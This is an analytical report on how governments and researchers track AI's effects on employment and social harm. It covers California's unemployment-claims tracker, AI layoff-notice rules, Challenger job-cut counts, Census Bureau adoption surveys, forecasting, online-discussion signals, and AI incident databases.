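Large layoffs leave records that hiring freezes don't. In the US, a big employer usually has to notify the state before it cuts many jobs at one site, and it often explains the cuts publicly. Many of the laid-off workers then claim unemployment insurance (UI), which states pay to people who lose a job through no fault of their own. California has gone furthest in using these records to look for AI's effects.

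### How California's tracker works

In May 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on AI and the workforce. The order gave the Employment Development Department (EDD), which runs UI in the state, 90 days to launch a dashboard on AI and jobs based on UI data, according to K&L Gates' *California Lays the Groundwork for More Sweeping AI Workforce Regulation* (2026). Twice a year until the end of 2027, EDD must also summarise what businesses say about technology's role in their hiring decisions.

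The dashboard opened on 25 June as the California AI-Unemployment Tracker. EDD developed it with the California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California. The state wants to use it to find out where people need retraining, job-search support or advice on health cover, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (2026).

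Everyone who claims unemployment insurance in California picks their last occupation from a standard list. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) gives each occupation two AI exposure scores, one based on the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues and the other on how often people had Claude do the occupation's tasks. Scores in the top quarter count as high exposure. On the 2023 ratings, that means 0.49 or more, which includes software developers and customer service representatives, while truck drivers and nursing assistants fall in the lowest quarter. The tracker follows the number and share of high-exposure claims by region, age, education, industry, gender and ethnicity.

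The matching is crude because California's list of occupations is much coarser than the one used for the scores. In their technical appendix, Hyman and colleagues give the example of a heading for computing and record-keeping jobs that covers fifteen occupations, with scores from 0.18 for stock clerks to 0.89 for statistical assistants. Everyone under that heading gets the employment-weighted average of 0.53. A stock clerk who chooses it therefore counts as highly exposed, as does an insurance clerk whose own occupation scores 0.83. Such errors blur the difference between the groups, so they are more likely to hide a rise in claims from exposed workers than to create one.

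### The first findings

There was no statewide surge in unemployment claims up to May 2026. Apart from the pandemic, claims from occupations with high, moderate and low AI exposure had moved roughly in parallel since 2019. Workers in highly exposed occupations filed 30.3 per cent of claims in 2023–25, compared with 27.8 per cent in 2017–19, but Hyman and colleagues report no statistically significant increase in the share. Newer data on Claude use gave the same result.

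Graduates were an exception. High-exposure claims from people with a bachelor's degree rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to more than 22,000 in July 2023. In May 2026 they were still about 16,000, roughly 23 per cent higher than in November 2022. Claims vary with the seasons, so comparing May with November is not ideal, but the May 2026 figure was also above the pre-pandemic level.

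Claims by graduates from less exposed jobs changed less, but this group is a weak comparison. Graduates filed only about 6 per cent of new claims from less exposed jobs, compared with 46 per cent from highly exposed jobs, so the group is small and its numbers fluctuate a lot. According to the appendix, the gap between the two groups was already changing before ChatGPT's release.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, high-exposure claims rose by more than half after ChatGPT's release and then stayed high relative to the rest of California. Hyman and colleagues regard this as some of their strongest evidence, because highly exposed workers in the two areas had followed similar paths beforehand. But many of the technology companies that over-hired in the pandemic and then cut back are in the Bay Area, so claims there would probably have risen even without AI. The average exposure of Bay Area claims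 had also started to climb several months before the release.

The mid-2023 peak came too early for AI to explain much of it. Hyman and colleagues argue more convincingly that pandemic hiring can't easily explain claims that were still high in 2026. They also name other possible causes, such as high interest rates, and call their comparison of groups descriptive. The comparison has only one figure per group per month, so it can't provide margins of error.

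Unlike the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the tracker shows no difference by age. This is weak evidence against the payroll result, since young workers are less likely to claim UI or qualify for it, and the tracker's charts leave out people aged 16 to 25 because there are too few of them. ADP's records show that fewer people have been leaving exposed jobs, while the tracker suggests that more graduates have been losing them. Both could be true, because departures include resignations, which may have fallen by more than layoffs rose.

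### The monthly releases

The latest release of California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) came out on 12 November and covers October. The table shows how the three-month average of high-exposure claims changed in each release.

| Month | Using the 2023 ratings | Using Claude records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2026 | 52,300 to 52,800 (+1.0%) | 70,300 to 72,500 (+3.1%) |
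| August 2026 | 52,800 to 52,200 (−1.2%) | 72,500 to 71,800 (−1.0%) |
| September 2026, not seasonally adjusted | 52,200 to 49,900 (−4.4%) | 71,800 to 65,300 (−9.1%) |
| October 2026, seasonally adjusted | 50,500 to 49,800 (−1.3%) | 65,800 to 64,500 (−2.0%) |

The lab described all four changes as within the range of recent fluctuations. The September release is confusing because the lab reported a modest increase after seasonal adjustment but printed unadjusted figures that fell. Anyone using such a series for warnings needs the same version, adjusted or unadjusted, every month.

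The October release appeared six days after the national unemployment rate for the same month, so the tracker is no faster than official statistics. Averaging over three months slows it further. If high-exposure claims jumped from 50,000 to 65,000 a month and stayed there, the average would reach only 55,000 in the first month and take two more months to show the full rise. The tracker's advantage is that it covers every claim and, unlike the weekly national totals of UI claims, records occupations.

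### The test on six employers

Hyman and colleagues tested whether UI claims would reveal AI layoffs by examining layoffs they already knew about. They used company statements, press coverage and a list of technology layoffs to choose six large employers that had publicly announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs, with cuts between March 2024 and April 2025. In each case AI seemed a more plausible reason than general cost-cutting. They took the planned layoff dates from legal notices the employers had filed, then counted UI claims by the employers' workers for ten weeks before and after each date.

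Before the layoffs, about 100 people a week filed unemployment claims, consistent with normal turnover. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs and stayed high in the following weeks. After allowing for normal turnover, the researchers estimate that about 58 per cent of the affected workers filed claims within ten weeks. A disproportionate number of the claims came from highly exposed occupations. Confidentiality rules prevent the researchers from giving figures for each employer.

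The 58 per cent figure is useful because well-paid staff might not have bothered to claim. California's unemployment insurance replaces half of a worker's previous pay, up to $450 a week. For a developer on $150,000 a year, the $450 maximum is about 16 per cent of salary.

The test shows that claims respond quickly to a large layoff, but not that the tracker can distinguish an AI layoff from any other. Showing that would have required a comparison group of technology companies that cut staff for other reasons. Claimants from those companies would probably also have come from highly exposed occupations, because the test used the score based on Claude records, which are heavily weighted towards programming. The test also relies on employers' own explanations for the layoffs.

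The researchers also knew where to look. A single round of layoffs would be too small to notice in the statewide figures. If 1,000 highly exposed workers lost their jobs and 58 per cent of them claimed over ten weeks, this would add about 250 claims a month to a total of around 50,000 that often changes by 500 or more. About 13,000 highly exposed workers would have to lose their jobs in one quarter to raise the three-month average by 5 per cent.

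### People who never appear in the claims

Unemployment insurance claims miss graduates who aren't hired and jobs that employers leave unfilled after someone resigns. If most firms cut hiring without layoffs, as Anthropic's business customers described, the tracker could stay flat for years while junior jobs disappeared.

Self-employed workers are also missing. A translation agency that switches to AI may stop sending work to its freelancers, who can't claim UI. Other people lose jobs but don't qualify because of their immigration status or because they haven't worked long enough. Some don't file a claim because they don't know about the benefit, find another job quickly or stop looking for work. The tracker works best for established employees of ordinary companies, who may be the last people employers cut.

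California Policy Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions about the California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) acknowledges most of these gaps and states that no existing dataset can definitively show whether AI caused a particular job loss. Employers may know, so several states have started to ask them.

### Layoff notices and New York's checkbox

Layoff notices come earlier than unemployment claims, because large employers have to give notice before a layoff and workers file claims after it. SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025) summarises the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, which requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of layoffs that affect at least 50 workers at one location. New York's version covers companies with 50 or more employees and requires 90 days' notice.

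A layoff notice gives the place, date and number of workers. Blake (2026), in *List of companies laying off employees in December*, reports that Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream will lay off 1,095 workers in Bakersfield and 448 in Tulare, both in California, on 19 December, and 803 in Laurel, Maryland, on 20 December. An observatory could learn of such cuts two or three months before the first unemployment claim.

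But notices cover only a small share of layoffs. Blake found just over 4,000 workers whose jobs were due to end in December, 2,346 of them at Dreyer's. The federal JOLTS survey usually records well over a million layoffs and dismissals a month. A company that cuts 40 people in each of ten offices may not have to file a notice.

Ordinary notices also leave out whether AI contributed to the layoff. In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul told New York's labour department to collect this information. Since March 2025, employers in the state have had to indicate on the form whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses. Those that tick the box must specify the technology, such as AI or robots (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025).

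More than 160 companies filed layoff notices in the first year or so, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review (2026). In December 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) also reported that no New York notice had cited AI.

If technology had contributed to one in fifty of these companies' layoffs, and every company had answered accurately, the chance of 160 unticked boxes would be about 4 per cent. So either technology played almost no part in large layoffs in New York, or some employers left the box blank when they should have ticked it. The second seems more likely, because the box covers any form of automation and technology need only have contributed to the layoffs. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what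 counts.

### California's new notice law

California's executive order also called for a review of the state's notice rules, with recommendations due by mid-November, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Aims to Soften AI's Impact on Workers* (2026). Before they were due, Newsom signed SB 951 on 30 September. The law requires employers to add information about AI to their layoff notices when AI or other automation "wholly or substantially" causes the job losses (Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026)). The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and potential penalties. Giella reports that the law takes effect in July 2027 and that EDD will publish a statewide summary every quarter.

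The California wording is stricter than New York's "contributed". This should make a company's "yes" more meaningful, but it also makes it easier to justify answering "no". A company that cuts 100 jobs partly because of AI and partly because of falling sales could reasonably decide that AI was not a substantial cause. The law also leaves the size thresholds unchanged, so it applies only to layoffs that already required a notice, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026).

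In June the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 951* (2026) described an earlier, much broader draft that would have required employers to notify EDD when they stopped hiring entirely because of AI or other automation. This could have produced an official record of jobs that employers chose not to create, which is the biggest gap in all the sources so far. It might also have drawn as many blank answers as New York's checkbox, because a manager can easily find a second reason not to recruit.

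Giella reports that Connecticut has tied its layoff notices to AI since October. New York's legislature has passed a bill that could require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring (The Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). The bill was still waiting for the governor's signature in late August. Members of Congress have proposed national reporting of AI layoffs.

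### The Challenger counts

Employers blame AI much more often in public announcements. The best-known count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps companies handle layoffs and dismissed workers find new jobs. Every month it adds up the job cuts US employers announced and sorts them by the reason given. AI first appeared among the reasons in 2023.

The table's 2026 totals come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and its 2025 totals from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). Giella gives the AI figure for 2026 so far, and CME Group (2026) gives the May figures. The AI figures for the last two months come from a Chinese news item, CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), which puts November's figure at more than 16 times October's.

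| Period | Announced job cuts | Blamed on AI | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | About 1,300 at most | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

Announced job cuts blamed on AI rose by 160 per cent in a year when all announced cuts fell by 41 per cent. AI's share of the total rose partly because government agencies, which announced huge cuts in 2025, announced 92 per cent fewer in 2026. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been 12 per cent. The 142,393 cuts blamed on AI amount to fewer than one in every 1,000 jobs in the country.

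The monthly share swings between 3 and 40 per cent, mostly because a few large announcements can dominate a month. In November 2026 Procter & Gamble announced that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, partly through automation. Blumenfeld reports that consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and that employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble's plan probably accounts for much of the month's total. If the plan covered 15,000 jobs and the cuts were spread evenly, about 300 jobs would go each month until the end of 2030, some of them through retirement. Challenger counts them all in the month of the announcement. CME Group warns readers to treat the report with caution for reasons like this.

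News reports often treat planned job cuts as jobs already lost. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), for instance, reported that employers "shed" 75,321 jobs in November, but that figure counts announced cuts. Official figures the next day showed that US employers had cut 6,000 jobs that month, while forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Most of the announced cuts could not yet have happened, so the official decline is not evidence of them. The official figure is also a first estimate of the net change in jobs, and the unemployment rate fell from 4.1 to 4 per cent.

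The range of companies that cite AI may be more informative than the number of job cuts they attribute to it. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, told reporters that consumer products makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI. Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November for all reasons, the most on record for that industry. An observatory could count how many companies and industries cite AI each month, so that one large layoff plan would not look like a trend.

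### Why employers may overstate or understate AI's role

The New York notices and the Challenger count cover different sets of companies, but that alone cannot explain the gap between zero and 21 per cent. Employers probably answer differently depending on who will read the answer.

AI is an attractive reason to give investors for layoffs. It suggests that the company is modernising, whereas falling sales or too much hiring in 2021 suggest that its managers made mistakes. A company that sells AI has an extra incentive, because the cuts advertise its product. Companies can also truthfully cite AI for quite different decisions. One may already have software that does the work, another may expect to have it next year, and a third may be cutting staff to pay for data centres. Only the first has displaced workers in the sense used here.

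On a government form, however, employers have reasons not to attribute layoffs to AI. Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a company that sells layoff software, told Bloomberg that doing so carries "real reputational risk", according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). A union or a journalist could also quote a ticked box, and the employer has little to gain from ticking it.

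Some employers may not know whether AI caused their job cuts. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* points out that companies can take decades to reorganise fully around a new technology. By then, managers may no longer connect the missing jobs with the software. Lawyers who spoke to the Daily Journal about California's order expected arguments over what counts as AI and whether it directly caused a job loss.

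Even an honest employer may not be able to give a single reason for its layoffs. Suppose a software company with 1,000 staff loses a large client and needs 100 fewer people. Its programmers have also become faster with AI, so it can manage with another 50 fewer, and it lays off 150. A count that allows one reason per announcement would record 150 AI layoffs if the company cites AI and none if it cites economic conditions. The best estimate is that AI accounts for about 50 of the layoffs, which a checkbox can't record.

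An observatory could test how informative employers' stated reasons for layoffs are. From July 2027, California will have both layoff notices that include any AI explanation and unemployment claims that record each claimant's last occupation, covering the same layoffs. The state's Employment Development Department could compare companies that blame AI with similar companies that don't. It could check whether their claimants come from occupations more exposed to AI and whether the companies advertise the same jobs again within a year. If the two groups looked alike, the stated reason would add little to the information in the claims.

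## Surveys, expert forecasts and online discussion

Researchers can use surveys to ask employers who are still hiring, and their staff, about AI directly, whereas a layoff notice records an employer's view only once it has decided to cut jobs. Survey answers come back quickly but depend heavily on the wording and on who replies. In late 2025, three American surveys gave AI adoption rates of 18, 41 and 78 per cent.

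### The Census Bureau's survey of businesses

The Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI since September 2023 in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). It divides a sample of 1.2 million businesses into six groups and surveys a different group every two weeks, so each business receives the survey every twelve weeks. The bureau publishes results within days. On 22 October 2026, it published the answers it had collected from 5 to 18 October, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

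Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's chart of the bureau's data, shows that 24.6 per cent of businesses used AI in at least one business function in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3 per cent in the first half of November 2025. Large firms use AI most. Averaging the six latest rounds, Willison found that about 41 per cent of firms with 250 or more employees used it, compared with 21 to 24 per cent in each size group below 50.

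Each round of the survey goes to 200,000 businesses, but about 20,000 answered in late 2025, as Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note. The response rate was therefore about 10 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the household survey behind the unemployment rate. With 20,000 answers, chance error is small, but the results could be biased if businesses interested in technology are more likely to reply.

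### Two changes of wording in a year

Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", so a furniture maker that used a chatbot only for its invoices could truthfully say no. The bureau then widened the question to "any of its business functions", and the measured rate of AI use rose from about 10 to about 18 per cent. The rate for manufacturing rose by 7.5 percentage points, more than doubling, probably because manufacturers use AI more in the office than on the production line.

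The narrow wording may also have produced a false alarm about adoption. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the bureau's figures in which AI use by the largest firms seemed to fall from about 14 to 12 per cent. Under the broader question, the rate for those firms rose from about 30 per cent in February 2026 to about 41 per cent in October. The two series don't overlap, so nobody can tell whether the dip was real.

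The second change came on 19 October 2026. To comply with a presidential order, the bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and notes that this was formerly called AI. The share of businesses answering "do not know" has since risen to 13.9 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). It was 10 to 11 per cent in late 2025. No one has established that the new name caused the rise.

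The bureau could have measured the effect of the new wording by sending the old version to half of one group and the new version to the other half. With about 10,000 answers to each, it could have detected a gap of roughly one percentage point. An observatory that relies on such a series should insist on this kind of test before any change.

### What firms report about headcount

The bureau has twice asked how AI affected a business's total employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment*, by the economist Tabarrok (2026), compares the answers. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8 per cent reported an increase and 2.6 per cent a decrease. Two years later the figures were 2.3 and 2.0 per cent, and 95.7 per cent reported no change. By then 18 per cent of firms were using AI, and Tabarrok thinks the answers come only from those firms. If he is right, only about 0.4 per cent of all firms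 reported that AI had reduced their employment.

Executives elsewhere give similar answers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's employment over the past three years.

These answers are good evidence against large job losses so far, but a poor test of the fall in junior hiring that the payroll records show. An insurer that stops recruiting trainees and hires experienced staff instead would correctly report no change in headcount. The question also records only the direction of a change, so a bank that cut 5,000 jobs and one that cut 50 would give the same answer. And if a firm grew by 2 per cent when it would otherwise have grown by 5, its managers would have to estimate what would have happened without AI to report the effect correctly,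 which few have any reason to do.

### Why the adoption rates differ

The main American survey of workers is the Real-Time Population Survey. Since August 2024, researchers have asked a nationally representative sample of 5,000 to 6,000 people every quarter whether they use generative AI for their job. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions business executives every month in its Survey of Business Uncertainty, and in November 2025 it asked 1,032 of them about AI.

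The table draws on Allen for these two surveys. The BTOS figures come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which analyses extra questions that the bureau added from November 2025 to January 2026.

| Survey | What the rate measures | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BTOS | Firms that use AI in a business function | 18% |
| BTOS | Share of employees who work at those firms | 32% |
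| BTOS | Firms whose workers use AI for work tasks | 23% |
| BTOS | Share of employees who work at those firms | 41% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Share of employees at firms that use LLMs | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Share of employees at firms that use any of seven kinds of AI | 78% |

The same BTOS responses give an AI use rate of 18 per cent when every firm counts equally and 32 per cent when firms are weighted by employment. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 per cent of American firms but employ 56 per cent of workers. If 41 per cent of these large firms use AI, they add about 0.4 percentage points to the first rate and 23 to the second.

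Workers used AI for their tasks at 23 per cent of firms, but only 18 per cent of firms reported using it in a business function. This means that at least 5 per cent of firms had staff using AI that the firm did not count as its own use.

Even after both adjustments, the surveys of firms and workers don't agree. According to the firms, 41 per cent of employees worked somewhere that at least one person used AI for tasks, but 41 per cent of workers said they used it themselves. Both could be right only if everyone used AI at every firm where anyone did. Some of the people who fill in the bureau's form probably don't know what their colleagues do, and Allen suggests that they may still take the question to mean substantial use. In the workers' survey, someone who asked a chatbot one question last month can reasonably answer yes.

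The executives' answers show the effect of wording most clearly. The Atlanta Fed gave them a list of seven technologies, including robotics and machine learning, and 78 per cent of employees worked at firms that used at least one. For LLMs alone, the share was 54 per cent. Executives may also feel pressure to present their firms as AI users, which would inflate both figures.

Payment records don't depend on how survey questions are worded. According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of the businesses that use Ramp, a company that handles business spending, paid for an AI product in September 2026, about twice the BTOS rate. The blog's phrase "all businesses" is therefore too broad. The data also leave out free tools and AI features built into other software.

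Allen recommends choosing the survey that fits the question, with BTOS for the share of firms using AI and the population survey for the share of workers. An observatory should also take each trend from a single survey, because switching surveys could make adoption appear to double.

### What a yes-or-no question leaves out

In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for their job in November 2025, but only 12 per cent had used it every day in the previous week. More than two-thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI regularly, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Beech found that federal surveys of AI use often rely on yes-or-no questions, which don't measure how often or for how long people use it.

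Job cuts seem to be linked to how deeply firms use AI. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 per cent of firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions. Firms that used it in more functions or invested more in changing how they operate were more likely to report that AI had reduced employment. Once the analysis allowed for both, workers' own use of AI for tasks had no significant link with job cuts. These are only correlations, but they suggest that the headline rate is the wrong series to watch, because it rises when a florist tries a chatbot but not when a bank goes from using AI in three departments to using it in twelve.

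The bureau's extra questions already include a better candidate for early warning. Among firms where AI had taken over some employee tasks, the share reporting that it had taken over "a large number" rose from 2.4 to 7.1 per cent between the two winters. Firms reporting a large number are still rare, at roughly one in 700 businesses on Tabarrok's figures. But the bureau has asked the question only twice, two years apart, which is far too seldom for early warning.

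Household surveys can detect displacement that employers don't see. In a Census Bureau survey of June 2025, 4.5 per cent of adults, or about 12 million people, reported using AI instead of hiring a person, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026). Freelancers who lose work this way don't appear in unemployment claims or layoff notices. The results came out in April 2026, ten months after the survey, so they gave no early warning.

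### Forecasts by firms and experts

BTOS also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. According to TechInformed, the Bureau of Economic Analysis has compared those expectations with actual use. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 per cent, but it grew by 14 per cent. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20 per cent of businesses expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were using it by the second quarter of 2026.

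The later forecast was accurate, but it was not hard to make. About 18 per cent of firms already used AI, so a forecast of no change would have been only about three points out. Firms also know their own plans, which helps them forecast adoption but may not help them forecast AI's effect on jobs.

Forecasts of those effects conflict. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7 per cent over three years, or only seven jobs at a firm with 1,000 staff. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent. The executives' forecast deserves more weight because they decide whom to hire. But they also reported almost no effect over the previous three years, so they were predicting a change from what they had experienced, and nobody can check their forecast until 2029.

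Experts disagree more widely. For example, Amodei and McCrory, both of Anthropic, have made conflicting unemployment forecasts. A forecast that runs to 2030, as Amodei's does, can prompt governments to prepare, but nobody can check it in time to decide whom to trust. A good record of predicting what AI models will be able to do wouldn't be enough to decide this either, because unemployment also depends on whether employers act on those abilities.

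An observatory could learn more from experts by asking a fixed panel the same question about a published indicator every quarter. For example, it might ask for the chance that the Canaries Dashboard will show employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI falling by at least 5 per cent over the next year. It could then score each answer by squaring the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the fall happened and 0 if it didn't, so that lower scores are better. If the fall happened, an expert who had put the chance at 20 per cent would score 0.64 and one who had put it at 70 per cent would score 0.09.

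A change in the panel's average forecast, say from 15 to 40 per cent in two quarters, would serve as the warning. The panel would take years to build a track record, since each question yields one outcome a year. It may also add little lead time, because labour economists read the same payroll studies as everyone else and would mostly revise their forecasts after those studies appeared.

### Online discussion as an early signal

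People may discuss a workplace technology before their employers change any jobs. Cao, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?*, tested whether such discussion can predict changes in employment. They measured how much Reddit users and news articles discussed LLMs in connection with each of 13 groups of occupations. They compared this with job adverts on Indeed and with net hiring, time spent in jobs and time without work, which they calculated from about 4 million LinkedIn profiles. The main analysis covers June 2022 to June 2024.

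Online discussion reportedly predicts employment changes one to seven months ahead. Its link with net hiring mostly appeared at lags of one to three months. For job adverts, the lag was one month in healthcare and five months in computing on Reddit.

The evidence for these delays is a Granger test, which checks whether the past of one series improves the forecast of another. The researchers first predict this month's job adverts, Y, from the adverts of the previous p months. They then add the amount of discussion, X, in the same p months:

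Y(t) = a₀ + a₁Y(t−1) + … + aₚY(t−p) + error

Y(t) = b₀ + b₁Y(t−1) + … + bₚY(t−p) + c₁X(t−1) + … + cₚX(t−p) + error

If discussion is useless, the second equation should fit hardly any better than the first. The test statistic measures the improvement:

F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / p] / [RSS₂ / (T − 2p − 1)]

RSS₁ and RSS₂ are the sums of squared errors from the two equations, and T is the number of months. A large F means that discussion improved the fit by more than would usually happen by chance.

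By this formula, passing with p = 7 means that the last seven months of discussion help when taken together. It doesn't show that discussion runs seven months ahead, so the upper end of the "one to seven months" claim is weaker than it sounds.

The series are also very short. With 25 months of data and one month of discussion, the second equation has to cut the squared error by about 27 per cent to pass at the 1 per cent level the researchers used for job adverts. With seven months of discussion, it has to cut it by about 78 per cent. Reddit posts are unlikely to explain that much of what the adverts' own history leaves unexplained. More probably, both series were following trends, since discussion of LLMs surged after ChatGPT's release while job adverts fell from their 2022 peak. Many other things that grew over those two years might also have passed the test.

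The number of tests is another problem. Thirteen occupations, four measures, two sources of discussion and seven lags make up to 728 combinations. Even if discussion had no predictive value, about 36 of them would pass at the usual 5 per cent level, and Cao and colleagues describe no correction for this. More persuasively, they also repeatedly fitted the equations to ten months of data and forecast the months that followed. Reddit discussion improved forecasts of job adverts one month ahead in eight of the 13 occupations, but 25 months of data allow only about 15 forecasts per occupation.

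Passing a Granger test shows that one series helps forecast another, but not that it causes it. A new AI model could set off online discussion within days and lead employers to rethink their hiring months later, without the discussion influencing them. Staff might also post about AI because managers have already told them about planned cuts.

Online discussion can be useful for early warning even if it doesn't cause changes in employment. But the F statistic does not show whether more discussion comes before more jobs or fewer, which an observatory would need to know before issuing a warning. The study also used job adverts and online profiles as its outcomes, so it did not measure how far discussion runs ahead of official statistics. The link could also break when people discuss AI for other reasons. If a popular new chatbot doubled the number of posts by teachers while schools kept hiring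 as before, an observatory relying on this signal would raise a false alarm.

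## Incident databases and signs of social harm

An AI observatory also has to watch for harm outside the labour market, such as fraud, wrongful arrests and chatbots that encourage self-harm. The main sources are databases of AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. The best-known databases rely mostly on news reports, so they tend to include events that journalists notice but miss gradual change.

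### How one court filing became an incident

On 9 April 2026 the American law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion that contained legal errors made by AI. The motion is now Incident 1558 in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive that accepts reports from anyone.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how incidents are added to the database. Someone submits a source, such as a news article or court document, with its date and full text. An editor checks that it describes a specific event, that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without AI, and that the harm goes beyond ordinary inconvenience. An invented legal citation qualifies once it reaches a court, but not if a colleague catches it in a draft. The editor also looks for an existing entry, because a second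 article about the same court motion belongs to the same incident, as does any later penalty.

The incident has the date of the filing, not of the first news story. Its title includes "Reportedly" because the database contains public allegations without a ruling on whether they are true. The entry was probably added more than two months after the event, since an incident dated 17 June has a lower number.

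*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the OECD does this work with software. A news service groups articles about the same event and passes on those that involve AI. One language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm has happened, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common answer becomes the label. Another model writes the summary and checks whether the monitor already has a similar event.

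The software adds articles to an event for only four days. If a newspaper first covered the Sullivan & Cromwell motion a week after other newspapers, the monitor would probably count its article as a second event.

A third collection, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, uses a language model to classify AIID's reports by type of risk, cause and severity. It classed 51 per cent of incidents as intentional, and the most common purpose of the AI systems involved was making deepfake videos. The tracker is useful for sorting incidents, but it isn't independent evidence, and an observatory that added its total to AIID's would count incidents such as the Sullivan & Cromwell motion twice.

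### What the totals include

AIID had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026, after adding 148 incidents in three months (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards in early December. Its total is about twelve times as large partly because it includes hazards, a label the OECD applies generously.

Of the 17 newest entries on the OECD's list in early December, 11 were hazards. They included warnings from Bill Gates to Congress about jobs and cyberattacks and from an investor in Anthropic about human extinction, as well as two entries about the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. In September the OECD logged a hazard affecting workers when the head of the Australian bank ANZ warned of possible job cuts, though nobody had lost a job. A total that includes such entries partly measures how often prominent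 people talk about AI's dangers.

Neither database helps much in detecting job displacement. AIID put only five of its 148 new incidents in the group for economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms, and that group also covers petrol prices and rents.

The OECD's total can also fall. Successive versions of the OECD page showed about 17,630 in mid-September and about 17,050 a few days later. The OECD gives no reason there, but it has been reclassifying entries from before November 2024 with its newer method, which could explain the drop. Monthly changes in the total are therefore a poor measure of the growth of harm.

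### Why a count can rise

The AI Incident Database (AIID) recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The increase could mean that AI became more harmful, that more people used it, or that the press and the database's editors caught more of the existing harm.

More press coverage alone could produce a rise of this size. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters between an event and a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition of an incident. If half the events reaching each filter passed it, one in 64 would get through all six, so 20,000 harmful events would produce about 310 entries. If growing press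 interest raised the share reported from a half to three-quarters, the count would rise to about 470 with no change in harm.

The events in these databases are not a random sample. A shocking reply from an American chatbot that goes viral is much more likely to be included than a benefits office quietly turning down eligible people in a country with little press freedom.

Editors' choices also affect the counts. At least 15 of the 148 incidents newly added to AIID came from Kosovo, because Atherton looked into manipulated videos around its election and then worked backwards through local coverage. He warns against reading the cluster as a measure of how often harm occurred there. The total was about 40 higher than in the previous three months, and the Kosovo incidents account for at least 15 of that increase. Many of the added incidents were also old. Of the first 122 on the list, only about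 a third had dates within the three months, and one was from 2020.

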